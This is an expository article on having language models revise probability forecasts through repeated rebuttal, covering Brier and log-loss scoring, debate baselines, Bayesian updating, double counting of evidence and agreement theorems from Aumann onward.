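# Revising model predictions through repeated rebuttal: accuracy, convergence and failure

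## How repeated rebuttal works and how its results are scored

Repeated rebuttal is a way to get a prediction from a language model. The model gives a probability, a second model argues against it, and the first answers again after reading the argument. The exchange repeats until some rule ends it. The procedure is a form of multi-agent debate, in which several models read one another's answers before giving their final ones. A first answer may rest on an overlooked fact or a bad inference, and an opponent might expose the mistake. Only testing can show whether the final probability is more accurate than the first one, and more accurate than a plain average of several first answers. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

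Suppose a model, the *reviser*, is asked whether a city's new tram line will carry paying passengers by 30 June. It puts the probability at 0.80 because the track is complete and the operator has announced a May opening. This is its *single-shot prediction*, the number it gives before it reads any objection. A second model, the *challenger*, replies that the safety regulator has not yet issued a certificate and that the operator's last two lines each opened months late. The reviser lowers its probability to 0.60. The challenger then argues that driver training must be behind schedule too, but its only evidence is the same two late lines. This rebuttal contains no new fact, the reviser repeats 0.60, and the exchange stops. A *round* is a rebuttal and the revision that follows it, so this exchange lasted two rounds.

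### The choices that define a procedure

Almost every detail of the tram exchange could have been otherwise, and the published experiments differ on most of them.

Rebuttal protocols differ in who challenges the answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a protocol that many later studies copy. Several copies of one model answer independently, then each receives the others' answers with an instruction to give an updated response, and this second step repeats. Every copy both challenges and revises, and none is assigned to disagree. A single model can also challenge its own answer. One prompt in *iMAD* (2025) tells a model to answer, argue against that answer ("this is not optional"), then confirm a final choice and report its confidence in both lines of reasoning.

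A challenger may argue for what it believes or for a position someone has assigned it. *iMAD* also contains a debater of the assigned kind, whose prompt gives it a fixed initial stance and repeats this every round, although the debater may concede in later turns. If the challenger arrived at 0.30 on its own, its disagreement alone gives the reviser some evidence about the tram, but if an experimenter told it to disagree, only the content of its argument can count.

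Instructing models to be hostile can also change how much agreement they express without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave committees of two or three models 50 opinion questions with no right answer and instructed them on each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, against 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in over 90% of comparisons, whatever the mix of models. Frequent disagreement in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that any model changed its prediction.

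Models can exchange numbers, reasons or both. The published study most similar to the tram exchange, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), used both. Groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Each model was then shown all three forecasts with their reasoning and asked to revise its own once. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) shares less information. It imitates the Delphi method, which polls human experts in anonymous rounds, and gives each simulated expert only anonymised, aggregated feedback from the previous round.

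Whether the reviser sees its own earlier answer affects the results. Schneider and Schramm's models saw theirs among the three answers they were shown. In *Scalable Delphi*'s formal description, an expert's last number reaches it only through the pooled feedback. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested the effect on 198 hard science questions. When they put each question to the model afresh three times, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed it a fixed earlier answer and neutrally asked it to answer again, it changed only 8.8% of answers, and an explicit instruction to reconsider raised that to 16.7%. Seeing an earlier answer seems to make a model less likely to give a different one, and the wording of the request can weaken this effect.

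The number of rounds ranges from a single revision in Schneider and Schramm's study to twelve rounds in the longest runs of *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026). Round counts from different papers aren't always comparable. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) count the independent first answers as "round one", so their three-round debates contain two exchanges. Du and colleagues could lengthen or shorten debates by changing how the prompt told each model to use the others' opinions.

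### Scoring a probability

Many of these studies report accuracy, the share of questions that a model or team gets right. Accuracy doesn't reflect the change in the tram forecast, because 0.80 and 0.60 both count as "yes". Forecasts therefore need a score that uses the probability itself.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, (p − y)², averaged over all the questions, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score in a version that summed over both outcomes, which gives values twice as large as today's for yes-or-no questions. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. With natural logarithms, the tram forecasts score as follows.

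| Forecast | Brier, line opens on time | Brier, line is late | Log loss, line opens on time | Log loss, line is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Revised, 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The revision worsens the Brier score by 0.12 if the line opens on time and improves it by 0.28 if it does not. A single outcome is not enough to tell whether the revision was good. It improves the expected score whenever the true probability of an opening by 30 June is below 0.70, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Under log loss, the threshold is about 0.71.

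Both scores are *strictly proper*, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain: a forecaster who believes the chance is q gets the best expected score by stating q and nothing else. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

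The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can remove it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. A reviser that moves its forecast towards the challenger's without good reason therefore scores worse on average, as does one that ignores a good argument.

The Brier score and log loss penalize confident mistakes differently. A forecast of 0.99 for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while log loss rises to 6.9. For a forecast of 1, log loss is infinite. One extremely confident revision that proves wrong can therefore dominate the average log loss over a few hundred questions. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, which is a good reason to report more than one score. Schneider and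 Schramm used log loss as their main measure and repeated the analysis with Brier scores.

Comparing first and final answers also requires scoring both on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. If an experimenter scores first answers on every question but final answers only where the exchange converged, the final answers are probably being scored on easier questions.

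*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 0.80 happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained after only about half of the forecasts that gave rain a chance of 0.80 or more. In another of his examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 0.30 every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 in today's form. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about half that, because they distinguished wet occasions from dry ones. The constant forecast lacks *sharpness*, which for a yes-or-no question means probabilities well away from 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as maximal sharpness subject to calibration. In rebuttal, a challenger that lowers an overconfident reviser's confidence on every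 question alike may improve the reviser's calibration without helping it tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Three things that "convergence" can mean

Researchers often write that debating models converge, which can mean three different things. One is *stability*, where the reviser's probability has stopped changing from round to round. Another is *agreement*, where the parties now give the same probability or answer. The third is approach to the truth, which for forecasts can be seen only as a better average score over many questions. The tram exchange reached stability at 0.60, but not agreement if the challenger's own estimate was 0.30.

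Ratings can stabilise without the raters agreeing, and this is a valid result. The human expert panel behind *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* used stability as its stopping criterion, partly to avoid forcing a consensus and partly because a lasting split might be the real state of opinion. The organisers checked for agreement only after the ratings had settled.

Agreement between the models does not guarantee an accurate forecast. In a variant of the tram case, both models rely on the same news article, which wrongly reports that the regulator has issued the certificate. After two rounds both give 0.95, a third round changes nothing, and the line opens in September. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, worse than the 0.64 for the original forecast of 0.80.

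Models that initially disagree often end up agreeing on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which the models initially disagreed, and 469 of them, nearly one in four, ended in a unanimous wrong answer by the third round. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, between 94% and 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous by round twelve, and few models were still revising their answers. This agreement mostly reflects which answer had more votes at the start. Groups that started two against one and became unanimous after three rounds settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, and that majority was also the most common source of unanimous errors.

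Agreement among models carries some information, but it does not by itself show whether their shared answer is right. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of a DeepSeek chat model with and without messages from peers. Messages raised the share of groups reaching full consensus from 31% to 87%. Consensus on the right answer roughly doubled, and consensus on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%.

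### What a fair test compares

If the final prediction scores better than the single-shot one, the procedure as a whole helped, but even a large gain can have little to do with argument. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems with large numbers. A single copy answering once got 25.6% right, and a team after debate got 58.8%. But teams whose members revised alone, without seeing the other copies' work, got 61.0%, and teams that read reasoning about unrelated problems got 63.2%.

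The second comparison is with an *independent aggregate*, which is the majority vote, mean or median of several predictions that models make without any exchange. Pooling helps by itself because errors in separate answers partly cancel, so a gain over this baseline cannot be explained by pooling alone. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses pooling and exchange separately for this reason.

The aggregate of independent answers must have the same budget as the debate, but budgets can be measured in different ways. Ferreira and colleagues matched three models debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Across 23 open models and four tasks, single answers averaged 80.4% correct, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. But debate used 3.4 times as many tokens when those read are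 also counted, because each model rereads its peers' answers every round. Matching the methods on total tokens would have allowed the vote more than nine answers.

Debate sometimes scores higher than majority voting or single answers when each method gets the same number of model calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) tests whether models can infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten calls per method, GPT-4o scored 87.9% using debate, 86.7% using a majority vote and 85.7% using single answers.

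The third comparison gives the same model a second look with no rebuttal. Models often change their answers merely because someone asks again, and this baseline rules out that the asking, rather than the argument, did the work. Hao and colleagues ran all three baselines beside debate on 4,900 multiple-choice questions, with five copies of GPT-4o:

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
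| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after a second look alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

About half of the 2.2-point gain between the top and bottom rows comes from voting, and the rest comes from the second look. Peer reasoning had no net effect on accuracy, since relative to the second look it made 107 group answers newly right and 107 newly wrong. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, 37% of individual answers changed without any peer input. That rate depends heavily on the model (12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark), so a control run on one model cannot serve as the control for another.

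Few forecasting experiments meet this standard. Schneider and Schramm compared the median of three revised forecasts with the median of the three initial forecasts. The initial forecasts were independent, but they took half as many model calls as the revised ones, and the experiment did not test whether a model would improve by reconsidering its forecast alone.

Asking a model for a second look doesn't fully control for the effects of a rebuttal other than its argument, because a rebuttal also states a conclusion. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured how often six small open models abandoned a correct answer. A plain request to double-check overturned 10.3% of correct answers, six neutral reminder lines overturned 19.7%, and six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker and no reasons, overturned 66.5%. To show that a reviser responded to the reasoning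 in a rebuttal, an experimenter therefore also needs a condition in which the reviser reads only the challenger's conclusion. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used controls of this kind on debating panels. A second pass and seeing other panellists' answers explained most of the drop in disagreement, and the full debate added little.

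## What a rebuttal should do to a probability

To judge whether a reviser moved too far, one needs to know how far it should have moved. Bayes' rule supplies the standard. For a claim H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E), and P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) P(not H) / P(E).

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Updating on evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and *The distribution of calibrated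 likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) calls the added term, the log of the likelihood ratio, the weight of evidence.

Suppose a reviser gives a claim a probability of 0.60 and then reads a rebuttal. Past exchanges have shown the reviser that this challenger's rebuttals look compelling for 30% of true claims and 80% of false claims, and weak for the rest.

| Rebuttal | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
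|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.36 |
| Weak | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 5.25 | 0.84 |

The chance of a compelling rebuttal is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the rebuttal is as likely to be compelling as not. With a correct probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 before the rebuttal. Afterwards it is 0.230 if the rebuttal is compelling and 0.134 if it isn't, for an average of 0.182. Reading one rebuttal and weighing it correctly reduces the expected score by about a quarter.

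### The average revision

The average of 0.36 and 0.84 is 0.60, the number the reviser started with. Under any correct use of Bayes' rule, the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, average to the old probability, whatever the evidence. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* draws the practical lesson that merely expecting evidence should not shift a belief. If a reviser can expect a rebuttal, its 0.60 should already allow for that. If its forecasts fall on average after rebuttals, either the first forecasts were too high or the revisions are too large. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the property into a measure by testing whether a model's starting probability predicts its revision.

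The property fixes only the average change. Suppose a more fluent challenger's rebuttals look compelling 80% of the time against true claims and 90% of the time against false ones. A reviser at 0.60 then has an 84% chance of dropping to 0.57 and a 16% chance of rising to 0.75. It can predict with some confidence that its probability will fall, but the average is still 0.60. A run of small downward revisions is therefore not irrational in itself, as long as larger upward ones occur often enough to balance it.

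Rebuttal can still tend to move the probability towards the truth, because the average of 0.60 covers both the cases where the claim is true and those where it is false. With the first challenger, a compelling rebuttal appears only 30% of the time if the claim is true, so the reviser's probability averages 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.696. If the claim is false, it averages 0.456. The reviser cannot move to 0.696 in advance because it doesn't know which case it is in, and weighting the two averages by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.60 again.

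In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in general that the expected new probability of whatever is true is higher than the old one, or equal to it if the evidence is useless. They trace a stronger version to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who attributed it to Turing.

The words "on average" in that title matter because a single rational revision can be very likely to go the wrong way. In the paper's example, Alice gives a 0.1 probability that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five instead of one in six. If it is loaded, a single throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers her probability to 0.096. A five raises it to 0.118, so her average probability after the throw in this case is 0.1006, slightly higher than before. The theorem also assumes that the reviser has the likelihoods right, which we can't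 take for granted with a language model.

Two models that disagree will also have different expectations about the same exchange. Suppose the challenger's probability is 0.30 and it uses the same 30% and 80% figures. It then calculates a 65% chance of a compelling rebuttal and an average final probability of 0.528 for the reviser, while the reviser's own calculation gives an average of 0.60. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, show that when two rational parties disagree about a yes-or-no claim, each expects new information to move the other's belief closer to its own starting point, but not past it.

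### Evidence from an opponent who must disagree

An assigned challenger will write a rebuttal whether the claim is true or false, so the rebuttal's existence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not by itself change the reviser's probability. The essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates this with two people who each write down a conclusion about which box holds a diamond. A curious inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs the boxes show, but the conclusion of a clever arguer hired by one of the owners "is evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid."

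In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that a convincing case is some evidence for its conclusion. Making one takes work, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it, so arguers are more likely to succeed when they defend the truth. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the challenger succeeds against false claims than against true ones.

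The fluent challenger has a small gap, so even a reviser that weighs its rebuttals correctly improves its expected Brier score only from 0.240 to 0.236. A reviser that mistakes the fluent challenger for the first one moves its probability to 0.36 or 0.84. Its expected score is then 0.275, worse than the 0.240 it would have got by ignoring the rebuttals. Making a challenger more persuasive can therefore make it less useful, if the extra persuasiveness also works against true claims.

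Restricting the challenger to true statements doesn't solve the problem, because it still chooses which ones to make. Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the case of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

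| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before seeing any results | 0.89 |
| Reported every head there was | 0.06 |
| Wanted to argue for heads, and picked three heads at random from those available | 0.59 |

An assigned challenger resembles the speaker in the last row. Three heads in ten flips are easy to find with either coin, so finding them is little evidence of which coin was flipped. The essay also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every argument from an interested party. In the tram example, the missing safety certificate is a fact about the line, however the challenger came to mention it. The reviser should discount only the impression that the facts it heard are typical of all the facts.

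The same reasoning explains why a weak rebuttal raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.84. A challenger that searched hard for objections and found only a poor one has shown that good ones are scarce. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested whether people reason this way. Its 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks averaged more or less than five inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each revealed one to the participant. One contestant had an incentive to make the participant say "longer", and the other "shorter". Taken literally, a six-inch stick from the "longer" contestant mildly supports "longer", but that contestant would have shown a nine-inch stick if there had been one.

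Before judging, participants said which stick they thought each contestant would show. Among the 485 who expected the strongest stick, barely favourable evidence backfired. Their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the 238 who expected a weaker stick, belief averaged 50.1. The experiment did not manipulate these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction. In the model Barnett and colleagues fitted, listeners who are sure that a contestant will show the best stick available should lower their belief in that contestant's side even after seeing an eight-inch stick.

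The reviser should therefore judge a rebuttal against what this challenger would have produced if the claim were false. The tram challenger's second rebuttal added no new fact, so the reviser should probably have raised its probability a little instead of repeating 0.60. The increase should be small, because a challenger that leads with its best argument will usually have a worse one second even when it is right. People are not good at adjusting for the strength of evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

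### Counting the same rebuttal again

The calculation so far covers one round. If the challenger spends the following rounds restating its first rebuttal in new words, the reviser should leave its probability unchanged. The challenger would have restated the rebuttal whether the claim was true or false, so each restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reviser that treats restatements as new evidence will multiply its odds each time by 0.375 if the rebuttal was compelling, or by 3.5 if it was weak.

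| Times counted | Probability after a compelling rebuttal | Probability after a weak rebuttal | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.840 | 0.182 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.948 | 0.206 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.985 | 0.234 | 0.836 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.996 | 0.249 | 1.083 |

Counting the rebuttal once improves the prediction, and each further count makes it worse. By the fourth round, the reviser scores worse than if it had never read the rebuttal. Under log loss, this happens by the third. After the first round, the changes in the probability also get smaller each time, so someone checking only whether the number settles would think the process was converging.

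In practice, a second rebuttal usually draws on the same source as the first and adds a little, rather than repeating it word for word. It should then count for something, but less than an independent rebuttal would. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much less for an artificial case in which one source issues three reports, each correct 65% of the time. When the three agree and their errors are independent, they count as three reports. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as only 1.70, so even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the second and third reports. They count as 1.27 at a correlation of 0.6, and as 1 if they are exact copies.

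Telling the reviser to count each source once is a natural remedy, but it can make the answers either more or less accurate. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on four models and 2,976 artificial cases, with prompts that disclosed how the reports arose, and compared the answers with the exact probabilities. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction literally, and their mean squared distance from the right answer rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 with independent reports and lowered it by 0.030 with exact copies. Whether a "no double counting" line in a reviser's prompt helps therefore depends on how much the later rebuttals repeat the earlier ones, which the person writing the prompt usually doesn't know.

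Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had software do the multiplication, using search results in place of rebuttals. For each batch of results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio. Because successive batches overlap, Murphy shrank the logarithm of every ratio by multiplying it by a common factor. On 80 questions, the best factor was at most 0.35 for every version of the method, and for one version it was zero, which means ignoring the evidence.

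The best version of the odds formula had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities. When the model read the same evidence and stated a new probability itself, the score was 0.088. The test favoured the formula, because Murphy chose the shrinking factor on the same questions used for scoring. The small factors may reflect poor ratings as well as overlapping evidence. The formula looks more useful as a standard for judging revisions than as a way of producing them.

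### A test that needs no likelihood ratios

To judge a single revision by the odds formula, an experimenter needs the rebuttal's likelihood ratio. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) calculates this ratio from the probabilities a model assigns to the evidence text under each hypothesis, then correlates the result with the change in the model's log-odds. An experimenter who has only a series of revised forecasts cannot do this, but can use the test in Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), which requires only the forecasts.

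They define the *movement* of a sequence of probabilities as the sum of its squared changes. The *uncertainty* at any point is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, and *uncertainty reduction* is the first uncertainty minus the last. For a rational reviser the two are equal on average, whatever the evidence. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a change from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals

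(2p − 1)(p − p′),

and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − p′ zero. In the worked example the reviser moves by 0.24 in either direction, so movement is 0.24² = 0.0576. Uncertainty falls on average from 0.24 to 0.1824, which is also 0.0576. Put informally, a reviser that keeps changing its mind ought to be learning something, and should end up more certain.

Suppose that over four rounds the tram forecast had gone from 0.80 to 0.60, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.70.

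| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.0400 | −0.0800 | 0.1200 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | −0.0300 |
| 0.75 to 0.55 | 0.0400 | −0.0600 | 0.1000 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0.0375 | −0.0150 |
| Total | 0.1250 | −0.0500 | 0.1750 |

The reviser has changed its probability a good deal and is less certain than when it began. That looks like overreaction to each rebuttal, but one sequence cannot establish it. The equality holds only on average, and a rational reviser sometimes meets evidence that points both ways. Adding the outcome as a last step brings total movement to 0.215 if the line opens on time and 0.615 if it is late. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, total movement in a sequence that starts at 0.80 would have to reach about 2.2 to reject rationality at the usual 5% level.

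The practical test is therefore whether the average difference across many exchanges is distinguishable from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 24 exchanges with as much movement as this one. When they applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified.

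The test has limits that matter for rebuttal. It cannot detect errors in revisions that start from exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is zero there. A reviser that ignores every rebuttal also passes, because its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. For the double-counting reviser, the result depends on where the sequence ends. Over its four rounds, it averages 0.088 of movement against 0.224 of uncertainty reduction, so it seems to move too little for the certainty it gains. With the outcome added, movement rises to 0.337 against a reduction of 0.240, so it seems to move too much. Experimenters who have outcomes should include them, because the outcome shows that the reviser's certainty was false.

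Augenblick and Rabin show that if each stated probability is the true belief plus independent noise, every revision adds twice the noise variance to the expected difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.005 per revision, or 0.02 over four rounds. Some excess movement in language models' forecasts may therefore come from sampling alone, and a control run without rebuttals gives an estimate of how much.

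## What is proved about repeated exchange: agreement is not the same as truth

Economists and computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, two parties who take turns announcing and revising a probability must eventually agree and, on average, become more accurate along the way. But the probability they agree on may not reflect everything they know between them, and language models often fail to meet the conditions.

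### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for a claim if their posteriors are common knowledge. This holds even if they have seen completely different evidence. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing their own evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

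The proof averages over all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is 0.7, she would hold 0.7 in every one of those situations, whichever piece of evidence she had seen. The claim must therefore be true in 70% of them, weighted by the shared prior. If Bob's posterior is also common knowledge, the same reasoning shows that it equals this share, so it is 0.7 too.

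Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d, and a claim that is true in a and d. Alice learns only whether the state is in the pair a, b or the pair c, d. Bob learns only whether it is d. The true state is a, so Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. But for all Bob knows, the state is c, in which case Alice would be unsure whether his number was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know whether Alice knows his number, so the numbers are not common knowledge.

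### Reaching agreement by announcing probabilities

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that parties can resolve such a disagreement by taking turns announcing and revising their probabilities. If they share a prior and each can receive only finitely many different pieces of information, they reach the same probability in finitely many steps. In Aumann's example, this takes four announcements.

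| Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 in any state |
| Bob: 1/3 | The state is not d, or he would have said 1 |
| Alice: 1/2 | The state is not c, or she would now have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | They agree |

Alice's second announcement resolves the disagreement even though it repeats her first. Each party works out what the other must have seen to announce that number, rather than bargaining or compromising.

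An exchange can still be making progress while the stated probabilities stay the same. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for a stalemate of any length, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for that long and then agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), gives an example in which the parties announce 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4. Nearly every repetition rules out some situations in which the speaker would have been certain. In another of the paper's examples, the parties agree on 1/4 for four announcements and then jump to 3/4. So even between perfectly rational parties, neither stable probabilities nor agreement guarantees that the exchange has finished, which complicates any practical stopping rule. These cases are contrived, though, and when a language model repeats 0.60, it is more likely that no new considerations remain.

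Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that, for any finite list of announced probabilities, they can construct a prior and evidence that would lead two rational parties to produce it, provided nobody contradicts a party that has announced 0 or 1. A single exchange therefore does not prove bad reasoning, even if the forecasts swing from 0.99 to 0.01 and back.

### Two coins

The agreed number can also differ from the one the parties would reach by pooling their evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the claim is that the two results match. Whatever either of them sees, the probability of a match is 0.5, so both announce 0.5. Since each would have announced 0.5 whichever result they saw, neither learns anything from the other, and they repeat the same number forever.

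Alice's and Bob's forecasts agree, never change and are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.25. If Alice had said "mine is heads", Bob would have known the answer, and his score would have been 0.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who warned of such gaps, also showed that they are rare. With probability 1, the process takes the parties to the pooled answer in one step. The coin example works only if the coins are exactly fair. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Alice announces 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, so Bob can tell from her number how her coin landed and work out whether the two coins match.

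This is less reassuring for language models because it requires exact numbers and a listener who can decode them. A model that rounds its forecasts to the nearest 0.05 outputs 0.50 for both sides of the slightly biased coin, and random variation of a few points between samples would also hide the difference.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a version of the problem on language models. One model knew what a customer had ordered, including the connector type, and another knew the specifications of the product delivered. The task was to determine whether the product was compatible with the order. Combining the models' probabilities with a formula that is optimal for independent evidence gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Forwarding the underlying specifications to a model instead gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly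 the right probabilities for what they could see, so in their case the loss of accuracy came from sending only probabilities.

Exchanging probabilities is enough to pool the parties' evidence when that evidence is independent given the truth. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 0.50, and each then sees separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both announce 0.80, so they agree at once, but the pooled odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 0.94. Bob can calculate this from Alice's number without seeing her evidence, provided he knows that it is separate from his. If they had both read the same article, 0.80 would already be right. In a task with independent evidence, where three models each had their own sensor reading, Chu and Shen's formula recovered the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of evidence.

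This example also shows how an exchange could be more accurate than an aggregate of independent answers. The mean and median of the two first answers are both 0.80, and averaging them can't produce 0.94. Which number is right depends on whether the evidence overlaps, and that can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

A bare probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In an illustration from Aumann, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Someone who tosses it once and gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who tosses it four times and gets three heads. Suppose Bob has seen one head and three tails, which gives him 1/3. If Alice's 2/3 comes from four tosses, the pooled answer is 1/2. If it comes from one toss, the pooled answer is 3/7, or about 0.43. Aumann's theorem implies that they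 would eventually agree by announcing probabilities alone, but they would agree immediately if they reported their tosses, as in "three heads in four tosses".

A challenger should therefore state the facts behind its number. In the coin example, "mine is heads" taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not an argument for or against a match, and a challenger asked only to cast doubt on the claim would have no reason to mention it. Asking the challenger what relevant facts it has, as well as why the reviser is wrong, would bring out more facts like this.

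Sometimes one party must ask before the other can know what is relevant. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one model held a repair manual listing a decision for each error code, and a second model, the reader, knew which code had appeared. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. The reader got 74 of 100 cases right when the first model sent entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the reader sent the code first. Writing the table more compactly removed this advantage for manuals of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the reader received the whole table but still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

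### How many announcements agreement takes

Finitely many steps could still mean an absurdly long conversation. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that it need not. If two rational parties with a common prior announce their probabilities in turn, then after at most

1/(δε²)

announcements they will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within 0.10 with 90% probability takes at most 1,000 announcements, or 500 rounds. Surprisingly, the limit doesn't depend on how much the parties know.

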